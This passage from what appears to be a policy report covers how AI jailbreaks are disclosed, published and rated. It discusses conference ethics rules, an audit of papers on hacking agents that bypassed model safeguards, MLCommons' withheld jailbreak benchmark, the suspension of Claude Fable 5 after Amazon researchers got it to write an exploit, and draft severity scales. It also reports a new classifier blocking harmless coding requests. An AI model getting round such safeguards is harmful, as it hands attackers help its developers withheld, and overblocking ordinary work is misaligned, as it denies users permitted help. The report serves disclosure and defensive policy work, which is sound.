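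Universal jailbreaks seem to be exactly what the agreement is for, but it leaves gaps. The companies behind three of the eight services in CERT/CC's notice, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, are not members of the forum. An independent finder also has to rely on a member to pass the report on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum's members to publish how much they use the channel. Those figures would show whether Longpre and colleagues, who found little sign of sharing, missed private exchanges.

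Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade them against a common rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share data for training their classifiers. When the embargo ended, the finder could publish with credit and would receive a reward from a fund financed by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

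This would address most of their complaints, and the statistics alone would be a considerable improvement. On information sharing in general, Meserole argues instead that it is faster to strengthen channels people already trust than to build new institutions. That may be true for the six companies in the forum, but it offers less to a finder who has no trusted contact at any of them.

A clearinghouse would have to hold working jailbreaks to grade them, and the collection would be an obvious target for theft. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally. Funding from developers could make it harder for a clearinghouse to grade their failures harshly, and identity checks would put off people who want to remain anonymous. Developers would also have to agree to take part.

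The US government's experience with ordinary software flaws is a further reason for caution. Its Gold Eagle programme is meant to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI helps to find. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would often have no complete patch to wait for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the finder publish a general account after a reasonable period even without one, but would still keep the full prompts private.

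## What conferences and benchmark publishers require

Academic researchers who find an exploit usually want to publish a paper about it, no matter how they report it to the developer. The four leading computer security conferences can all reject a paper on ethical grounds. They also press authors to share the code and data behind their results, which in a paper on jailbreaks may be the jailbreaks themselves. Publishers of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a test of resistance to jailbreaks is a collection of jailbreaks.

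### The ethics rules of the security conferences

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. For the 2026 conference, every paper had to include an "Ethical Considerations" appendix. In it, authors identify everyone the research or its publication might affect and describe the possible harms. They also explain what they did to reduce those harms, which ones remain, and why they decided to go ahead. The organisers add that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish. They can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate, even if a university's ethics board approved the research.

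Authors must tell the responsible party about a flaw as soon as they find it, and state in the paper whom they told and what happened. If they haven't told anyone by the time they submit, the conference may reject the paper unless they argue convincingly that waiting was better for the people at risk.

USENIX Security doesn't automatically reject papers from researchers who broke a company's terms of service. It expects them to have weighed the risks and concluded that the breach was appropriate, and it accepts that some will prefer to leave out the details. This policy is much more lenient than the developers' terms, but an author who explains the breach has admitted to it in print.

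The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) also required an ethics section in 2026, but authors who saw no ethical issues could write "None". ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires one only for papers that raise ethical concerns, and refers authors who want detailed guidance to the USENIX policy. NDSS makes the section optional, but it requires authors to address the harm that publication could do and may reject a paper "regardless of scientific merit" if they fail to.

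| 2026 rules | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Always | Always, but may be "None" | If the work raises concerns | Optional |
| Telling those responsible for a flaw | Before submission, unless authors justify a delay | By the deadline for replying to reviewers | Follows USENIX | For serious flaws, report or discuss a plan |
| Code and data | At submission, or explain why not | Strongly encouraged | Within three days of submission, or explain why not | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |

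IEEE S&P has made its ethics rules a little stricter for 2027. Papers on new modes of attack should now discuss in detail whether and how someone could use those attacks for harm. The conference also encourages authors who see no ethical issues to explain how they reached that conclusion. NDSS has kept its ethics rules unchanged.

The duty to report a flaw does not always obviously cover jailbreaks. IEEE S&P's wording, "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", seems broad enough to include them, and USENIX Security lists jailbreaks among the attacks it wants papers about. But disclosure habits differ between fields. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosure as effectively a requirement for security papers that find flaws, but only four of the 19 privacy papers it examined reported any disclosure.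 The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers who think of a jailbreak as bad model behaviour rather than a security flaw may not think to report it.

Conference schedules give developers a fair amount of time to fix flaws. If authors told a developer about a jailbreak on 5 February 2026, the second submission deadline for USENIX Security, the developer had 188 days before the conference published the paper on 12 August, compared with the 90 days Project Zero allows. However, USENIX Security lets authors give talks, post the paper online or announce the flaw publicly while the paper is still under review. IEEE S&P also lets authors post their papers online, and NDSS discourages this but doesn't forbid it. A conference can therefore reject a paper on ethical grounds months after the exploit in it became public. The threat of rejection mainly deters authors who care about publication,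 and it works best before they post anything.

The large machine learning conferences, where many jailbreak papers appear, have generally asked for less. NeurIPS began requiring a broader impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the following year. Authors state on the checklist whether they discuss possible misuse and whether they put safeguards on risky models or data, and they can usually answer "no" if they give a reason. ICML requires an impact statement, but in 2025 it still offered a stock sentence for authors who had nothing particular to highlight. ACL, the main conference on language processing, has a similar checklist with a question about risks. Reviewers at all three can flag a paper for a separate ethics review.

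### Where ethics rules conflict with open science

USENIX Security requires authors to provide their code and data when they submit a paper, so that other researchers can check and repeat the work. It accepts some reasons for withholding material, such as preventing attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed". ACM CCS has a similar exception for attack methods when releasing them would be premature.

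Both exceptions assume that release will eventually be safe, but a jailbreak may never be safe to release. Authors who want to withhold jailbreaks permanently have to justify that themselves.

USENIX Security also makes it difficult to share material only with reviewers. If authors provide material at submission, the conference accepts the paper only on condition that the material stays publicly available. As the rule is worded, a team that shows reviewers its full set of jailbreaks must publish them if the paper is accepted. The team can withhold the jailbreaks and explain why, but then the reviewers have to take its results on trust.

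The conference's call for papers allows exceptions to its sharing requirement, but secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, on the website for the conference's checks of code and data, mentions none. It says that failure to share material "publicly and permanently" will lead to immediate rejection. The call for papers is presumably the better guide, but a cautious author could easily conclude from the policy that withholding a jailbreak would get the paper rejected.

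ACM CCS handles this better by encouraging authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted material, and by binding reviewers to strict confidentiality. But in January 2026 it announced that intruders had downloaded about 500 papers and attachments through a flaw in HotCRP, the website it uses for submissions. The intruders couldn't see the authors' names or change anything, and there is no report that the files included a dangerous exploit. Still, authors with a working jailbreak have good reason to send reviewers a redacted version.

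The conferences also check whether code works, which can put testers at risk. secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts* for NDSS 2026 tells authors to flag any code that is malicious or destructive by design so that testers can take precautions. These precautions don't protect anyone else who might download the code.

### What papers on hacking agents report

Security researchers have built many AI agents that break into computers on their own. Anyone who obtains such an agent can point it at a new target, so papers about these agents are a useful test of how the field handles dangerous material. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audits 54 of these papers, published between 2023 and 2026.

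Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers through Scopus, a database of academic publications, and another 19 among papers that cite two early works in the field. Each paper had to present a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks, and to report results from running it. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice and programs that only write exploits. Happe scored the papers and discussed the difficult ones with Cito. Two AI models then scored the papers separately, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement.

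The scoring covers eleven dimensions. Happe and Cito took ten from the 2026 rules of six security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to research ethics that most of those conferences recommend. They added the eleventh, the effect of better future models.

| Dimension | What the 54 papers report |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 68% have one, 37% in a separate section |
| Who is affected, and who benefits | All name at least one group; 56% name two or more |
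| Harms against benefits | 44% mention both; 7% weigh them and justify going ahead |
| Dual-use risk | 57% recognise it |
| Better future models | 17% discuss them; 4% mention that they could increase abuse |
| Protecting the experiment | 91% describe at least one measure |
| Ethics review | One paper reports one; nine others arguably needed it |
| New software flaws | The one paper that found any reported them |
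| Bypassed safeguards | Nine papers bypassed a model's safeguards; none reports telling the developer |
| Release | 39% released code and another 11% printed attack prompts; 7% withheld or restricted code for security reasons; 43% don't say |
| Advice to defenders | 31% give some; 7% give advice specific to AI attackers |

Happe and Cito found that 57% of the papers recognise the dual-use risk but only 15% report a concrete step against it. The steps they count are disclosing a flaw or a bypass, restricting the release, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Most of the safeguards authors describe, such as running the agent on an isolated network, protect the experiment but do nothing once someone else has the code.

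The size of the gap depends heavily on the definitions. Any mention of misuse counts as recognising the risk, but general advice on securing a network doesn't count as a concrete step. If it did, the share of papers taking a step would rise from 15% to 33%. Happe and Cito also made the most generous assumptions they could, including that everyone who didn't mention releasing code had held it back as a precaution. Even then, 96% of papers showed some awareness of the risk and 70% took a step against it. The assumption about code seems too generous, since many researchers leave their code unpublished just because tidying it up is tedious.

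The finding on bypassed safeguards is more striking, but the bypasses go back to the two early works from which Happe and Cito traced later papers. Happe and Cito wrote one of those two works themselves. They think researchers have come to see a bypass as a by-product of getting the agent to work, not as a finding worth reporting. Developers may also have already known about some of the bypasses, and many offer no clear way to report one. Three other papers mention contacting developers about dangerous abilities seen in a model, so not all the researchers were indifferent.

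Among authors who released code or prompts, 70% recognised the dual-use risk, compared with 44% of those who didn't. This may be because people who decide to publish an attack tool feel they have to defend the decision.

All of these figures cover only what the papers report, and authors may have taken steps they didn't mention, such as emailing a developer about a bypass. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules, so the audit is a baseline for judging those rules later and can't show whether they work. If the rules had applied, the 63% of papers without a separate ethics section would have failed a basic requirement of both USENIX Security and IEEE S&P.

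Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any. USENIX Security, for example, expects authors to list the harms they have not mitigated, so a team could release a hacking agent with no restrictions, say so and still comply. Reviewers could object, but the rules don't require them to. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly for advice to defenders and for disclosure of bypassed safeguards. The disclosure requirement would be easy to add to the existing rules, and authors who hadn't told the developer would at least have to explain why.

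### Publishing part of the work

Authors can also publish only part of their material. Suppose a university group has written a program that rewrites harmful questions as jailbreaks, and 120 of the 300 it produced worked on at least one of five chatbots.

The group could describe its method and leave out the prompts. Reviewers could then judge whether the idea is new and the experiment well designed, but they couldn't confirm that 120 prompts worked. How much the omission hinders an attacker depends on the method. A competent programmer could rebuild the program from a full description and generate new prompts, so leaving out the originals mainly stops people who would only copy and paste. If the group had found a simple trick of wording by hand, a precise description would be enough for an attacker to use it. Six papers in Happe and Cito's audit did roughly the opposite, printing their attack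 prompts without releasing the full code. An agent of this kind is largely a language model with a set of instructions, so the prompts may be more useful than the code.

Publishing only aggregate results, such as the success rate on each chatbot, reveals much less to attackers. They learn which chatbot to try first but don't get the prompts that worked. Reviewers can check the arithmetic and whether the sample is big enough, but not whether the 120 responses counted as successes gave dangerous help. This is a serious gap because researchers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that would achieve the harmful aim.

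Alternatively, a research group could keep the prompts private and give them only to people who ask and pass vetting. Anyone it approves can rerun the whole experiment, while an attacker can't get the prompts unless the vetting fails or the files leak. But the group then decides who may check its work, and it may be slow to approve a rival or someone without a university address.

Finally, the group could delay publication. USENIX Security lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the first day of the conference. Once the delay ends, both reviewers and attackers can get everything, so it helps only if developers strengthen their safeguards in the meantime. If the delay is long, the company may also have withdrawn the chatbot by the time the prompts come out, and then nobody can repeat the test.

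### How MLCommons published its jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI, combined several of these approaches in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and weapons of mass harm. They sent each request as written, then again disguised with various jailbreaks. The models gave unsafe answers 11.08% of the time without a jailbreak and 18.65% with one. Maple and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

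The MLCommons team published each model's overall grade and resilience gap, along with eight-model averages for each category of harm and each broad type of jailbreak. It also published the scoring rules and the measured error rates of the AI system that judged the answers. It withheld the names of the specific jailbreaks, the finished prompts, the code, and the judging system's prompts and settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions. So far, one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed how the team implemented the jailbreaks, which is a useful but not fully independent check.

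The first reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each category by its worst realistic outcome. The factors they considered included whether attackers mainly lack information or materials and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models.

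The concern that publishing jailbreaks helps attackers is weaker than usual here, because MLCommons didn't invent any of them. It took them from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find them too. But the team also tested different versions of each jailbreak on three models and kept the ones that worked best. Publishing those versions would save an attacker much trial and error.

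The second reason is that publishing the prompts can spoil the test. They can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can deliberately train the model to refuse them. The model then scores well on those prompts without being any safer against others. Developers could also tune their models to a public judging system, so MLCommons keeps parts of its own private. This reason would apply even if every prompt were harmless, and it still applies after a developer fixes a particular jailbreak.

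MLCommons has not fully protected the test. It chose the 264 requests from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer who doesn't know which ones were chosen could still train a model on the whole set. Maple and colleagues plan to use a private set in future.

According to Maple and colleagues, JailbreakBench makes the open release of jailbreak material a condition of submission so that results are reproducible. SORRY-Bench restricts access to its dataset and issues new versions. JBDistill regenerates its prompts so that models can't simply memorise them, but someone could still misuse the new prompts.

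MLCommons also withheld each model's results for each category of harm, but mainly because they weren't accurate enough. Its judging system still made too many mistakes, and 24 requests per category is a small sample. Child-safety experts had advised that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. Maple and colleagues expect to publish those once they can give proper margins of error.

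Secrecy makes some of the results hard to interpret. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with jailbreaks than without. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. The judging system may also have made mistakes. An outsider would need the models' answers to tell these explanations apart.

Outsiders also depend on MLCommons to admit its mistakes. After running the tests, the team noticed that it had used a version of one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, to write the prompts for one of the jailbreaks. Those prompts may have worked unusually well on that model and made it look worse than it is. The jailbreak supplied about one eleventh of the prompts, so leaving it out could lower the model's share of unsafe answers under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10, or six percentage points if R is 40%.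 Maple and colleagues calculate that the correction wouldn't change the model's grade. They disclosed the problem, but a reader can't rerun the test with that jailbreak left out, because its name is secret.

MLCommons also chose which models to test partly to keep the prompts private. It could control what happened to the prompts when testing open-weight models, but a company that runs its own model might keep a copy. Those companies' terms of service may also forbid this kind of testing. As a result, the first version of the benchmark leaves out the closed models behind the most popular chatbots.

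If MLCommons submitted the benchmark to a security conference, it would have to justify this secrecy. ACM CCS requires code and data for papers that propose a benchmark. Both CCS and USENIX Security list acceptable reasons for withholding material, and neither list includes keeping a test valid. The lists are only examples, so reviewers could still accept that reason. They might also point out that MLCommons could build its benchmark only because other researchers had published their jailbreaks in enough detail to copy. Even with that detail, the team sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers.

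## Rating a jailbreak's severity and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

How much of a jailbreak should stay private depends on how dangerous it is, but AI developers, researchers and governments have not agreed on how to measure that. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale. If others adopt it, the scale could affect how quickly developers fix a jailbreak and how they judge someone who publishes one.

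### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used, including classifiers that block many requests about hacking.

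Public claims of a jailbreak came first, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted what looked like forbidden answers about hacking and chemistry. Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

The government acted on a private report instead. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether Amazon told Anthropic about the problem before the report reached officials.

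On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report behind the order described how Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, so the security teams using that model lost access too.

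The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation. The model returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

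### Whether the jailbreak was serious

The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CNAS, the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes the post and adds that officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime.

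The administration had a reasonable argument. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. When someone gets past the safeguards within three days of release, officials can't assume the next person will stop at a few modest flaws.

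Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and objected that the evidence was only verbal. The order came three days after the release, and a jailbreak is hard to fix without seeing the prompts. Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 voluntarily, but that would have meant withdrawing its main new product based only on a description.

After receiving the report, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same things. It found that many could identify the same flaws, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

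These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the method. Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not describe the setup, which matters because a flaw is easier to find if the tester already knows which code contains it. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, while the government worried about what someone else might obtain by asking for more. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

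Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who had criticised NDAs in bug bounties, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. In a passage Willison quotes, she argued that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". Defenders find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, which often requires running an exploit against the patched program. Moussouris concluded that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and verifying patches.

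The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which fits that prediction. It is unclear how much the classifier improved safety, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws.

Anthropic's rules support the government's position slightly more than its account of the incident does. Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. The low-risk group includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic blocks many such requests only as a "safety margin", to be surer of catching dangerous ones. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in this group. But Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk, and the researchers obtained one exploit demonstration. That part of the bypass seems to have gone beyond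 the safety margin, even if a small model could have produced the same demonstration.

The government's response was also hard to predict from earlier cases. CNAS reports that the government imposed no export controls when Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Fable 5 is built on a model more capable of hacking, which may justify some of the difference. However, the institute had also jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges, and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's documentation, so the disagreement was about how much it mattered that experts could beat the safeguards.

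### How the draft scale works

Anthropic outlined its severity scale on the day the government lifted the controls and published a fuller draft within days. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The article also cites a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt. If developers can't prevent all jailbreaks, they have to decide which to deal with first.

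The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters give each jailbreak points on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
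| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

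Capability gain measures how much hacking skill a jailbreak adds, and ease of weaponization measures how little prompting skill it requires. A jailbreak that takes a practised prompter a week of failed attempts but then produces an exploit few human experts could write would score high for capability gain and low for ease. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If the model reports fifty flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to identify the real ones, and an attacker who has an expert needed less help to begin with.

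The rater adds up the points, and the total determines the initial level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a total of zero is informational and that the highest totals are critical. Writing G, B, W and D for the points on the four axes, in the order of the table:

initial level = the level for G + B + W + D, if G is above 0

initial level = CJS-0, if G is 0

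Adding the points makes sense if each one multiplies the risk. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and works on ten times as many targets is roughly a hundred times as dangerous, and adding points on such a scale is equivalent to multiplying those factors. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests it intended something like this.

The scale also needs a special rule for zero capability gain because it adds the scores from each axis. A public prompt that gets a model to explain a dozen attacks found in beginner's textbooks would collect many points for being broad, easy to use and public, even though it wouldn't help any attacker. Under Anthropic's rule, a rater who gives zero for capability gain stops there and records CJS-0. Mitchell mentions a similar example from the draft, a harmless SQL injection exercise like those in common tutorials.

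The rater can raise the initial level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another. The first reason corrects a weakness of adding points. A jailbreak that finds one critical, unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use gets no points for breadth, and none for discoverability if the finder keeps the jailbreak confidential. Its total could be modest even though a criminal might pay a lot for the result.

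### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, the severe flaw in Log4j that Alibaba Cloud reported in 2021. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large because the attacker learns of a way into a huge number of servers. If the jailbreak finds only this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, so the rater might have to use discretion to reach a suitable severity rating.

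If someone does the same with a present-day model, the capability gain is zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it, so the rater stops at CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the tools available to everyone else have improved. A CJS level therefore needs a date, because a jailbreak that was critical in one year may be informational a few years later even if the developer has fixed nothing.

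By the same logic, the Amazon jailbreak would rate at or near the bottom of the scale if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are accurate. This is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale while arguing that those tests showed the jailbreak was minor. But the principle is sound, and CNAS proposed something similar four days before Anthropic published its outline.

The principle causes trouble when several companies' models are equally vulnerable to jailbreaks. Suppose five models can write the same exploit once jailbroken. If raters count the other four as existing tools, each company can call its own jailbreak informational, and none has a reason to be the first to fix the problem. Anthropic's draft refers to "widely available" models but doesn't specify whether a model counts as available if it must be jailbroken first.

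### The same jailbreak before and after publication

Publishing a jailbreak affects a different axis, discoverability. Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes a model uncover a type of flaw that existing tools usually miss. A rater gives the method six points across capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization. The researcher needed months of specialist work to find it and has told only the developer, so it gets zero for discoverability and its total is six.

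The researcher then posts the full method. The model and what the method can do haven't changed, so the other axes still contribute six points. Discoverability goes from zero to its maximum, raising the total by that amount. If the new total crosses into the next level's range, the jailbreak is rated several times more serious. Otherwise, the rating stays the same. A higher rating seems about right as a description of risk, because thousands of people can now try something that two parties knew about before.

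A developer could use the new rating to deflect blame. If the researcher posted the method because the developer had ignored the report for four months, the developer could still truthfully announce that publication had raised the jailbreak's rating from medium to high. The rating wouldn't reflect the delay, because no axis records how long the developer knew about the problem.

Anthropic's draft offers some protection against this. A method that is easy to find gets full marks for discoverability even if nobody has published it, so publishing a method can raise its rating only if it was hard to find. But the developer may be the one who decides how hard it was. The draft is also ambiguous in one common case. If a trusted researcher confidentially reports a jailbreak that any amateur could have found, the wording supports full marks, because the jailbreak is easy to find, and also zero, because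 the researcher is keeping it confidential.

It would be fairer to publish two ratings, one with discoverability and one without, so that readers could see how much of the danger came from the flaw and how much from its publication. CVSS similarly leaves the availability of exploit code out of its base score and adjusts for it separately.

Giving zero to confidential reports also means that researchers who sign an NDA lower the rating of their own findings. If a developer based its rewards or deadlines on the rating, people who agreed to keep quiet would get less money and a slower fix. Confidentiality is also a poor measure of who knows about a jailbreak, because someone else may have found it even if the researcher who reported it has told nobody else.

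In June, the government restricted the model over Amazon's private report, even though that report would have scored few or no points for discoverability on the CJS scale and Pliny's posts, if genuine, would have received full marks. Officials probably cared more about the source's reputation, which the scale doesn't rate, than about how many people could get hold of the method.

### Who gives the rating

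Anthropic's draft doesn't name anyone outside the company to rate jailbreaks. The ban on lowering a level applies only after someone has assigned the points, so it does little to stop a developer from underrating jailbreaks of its own models by assigning fewer points.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft and want other developers to join in. They also want independent appeals. If a developer overrules the outside expert, they say, its leadership should have to approve the decision, and the number of such decisions should be published. A company could still lower jailbreaks' severity ratings, but outsiders would notice if it did so regularly.

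Resilient Cyber's article argues that a scale run by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. The article recommends an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks. OWASP is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers other AI flaws as well as jailbreaks. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members. Their involvement makes a merger of the two efforts plausible, but it also means that OWASP's project isn't fully independent of the developers.

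CNAS would have two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. They would then choose a response based on the rating, ranging from patching a single jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. In June, the government's order led straight to cutting off public access.

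This would take the rating away from developers, and testing every report on several companies' models would be an improvement. But under CNAS's plan the same process would also "authorize public disclosure", which would give the government a say over when researchers publish. CNAS doesn't explain what would happen to someone who published without authorisation. The NSA also gathers intelligence by exploiting software flaws, so it might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Critics have the same worry about China's rule that companies must report flaws to the government.

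### How other scales differ

CNAS proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" is close to Anthropic's capability gain, and a jailbreak rates low on it if the capabilities are already available elsewhere. Depth, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth matters for hacking because a real attack usually takes many steps, so a jailbreak that fails after the first answer is much less useful.

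CNAS's diffusion axis also usefully distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the finished prompt. A researcher who describes a method but leaves out the wording would get a lower rating than one who posts a prompt readers can copy. Under Anthropic's draft, both disclosures might count as already public.

0DIN, a company that buys reports of AI flaws, leaves publication out entirely. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

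score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of the tested AI companies whose models the jailbreak works on, M is the share of tested models it works on, S is the share of subjects it works for, and F reflects how dangerous the answers are. Suppose a jailbreak works on two of five companies' models, a fifth of all the models tested and half the subjects, and has an F of 0.8. Its score is 10 × (0.1 + 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.24), or 5.2. The score doesn't change if the finder posts the prompt, so a developer can't use it to blame the publisher, but a user also can't tell from it whether criminals are likely to have the prompt.

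0DIN's formula and Anthropic's draft can also give opposite results. 0DIN counts how many companies and models a jailbreak affects, up to five companies and 31 models. A jailbreak that works only on one company's most capable model therefore can't score above about 6.5, even with full marks for subjects and answers. On Anthropic's scale, the same jailbreak could be critical because no other model offers the same help. 0DIN's approach suits a buyer deciding which flaws affect the most products. Anthropic's is better for judging whether a new model gives attackers something new, which was the question in June.

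None of the three scales accounts for what a particular jailbroken system can access. Resilient Cyber's article notes that the same jailbreak may be embarrassing in a customer service chatbot but ruinous in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. Software security has already faced this problem. The article reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal patching deadlines on CVSS scores and now uses a method that also considers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Companies or officials could easily misuse a CJS level in the same way if they treated it as an instruction rather than one piece of information.

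### Harms the scale doesn't cover

Anthropic designed the CJS scale for hacking, but even there its ratings can conflict with Anthropic's own list of prohibited uses. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to refuse all requests to write ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays. If a jailbreak gets Fable 5 to write ransomware that is no better than what criminals can already download and doesn't speed up their work, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". That rating is defensible as a measure of added danger, but "informational" would be a strange label for a failure of the strictest safeguard.

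The zero rule works much worse for harms that don't depend on expertise. If a jailbreak gets an image model to make sexual pictures of a real person, the capability gain would be zero because other tools can already do this, but the person is harmed just as much. A severity scale for these cases would have to start from the harm to the victim rather than the user's gain in capability.

Biological weapons fit the scale better, because the main question is again whether the model gives people help they couldn't get elsewhere. Raters would need a baseline other than the scanners and exploit kits in Anthropic's draft, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest drawing on BioTIER, an existing standard. A low discoverability score also shouldn't reduce the rating by much, because one person who finds the method may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

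Anthropic asked for criticism when it published the scale, but no revised version has appeared. In late November 2026, the scale still covered only hacking, and Anthropic still described it on its page as an early draft.

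## How disclosure rules affect finding and fixing exploits

Disclosure rules can affect how many people search for exploits, whether they report what they find, and how fast the developer fixes the flaws. The same rule can improve one of these and worsen another. A $50,000 reward with an NDA may attract people who want money but deter people who want to publish, and it also removes the publicity that might hurry the developer. There is more evidence on finding exploits than on reporting or fixing them, but it comes mainly from contests that weren't designed as experiments.

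### A closed bounty and a public challenge

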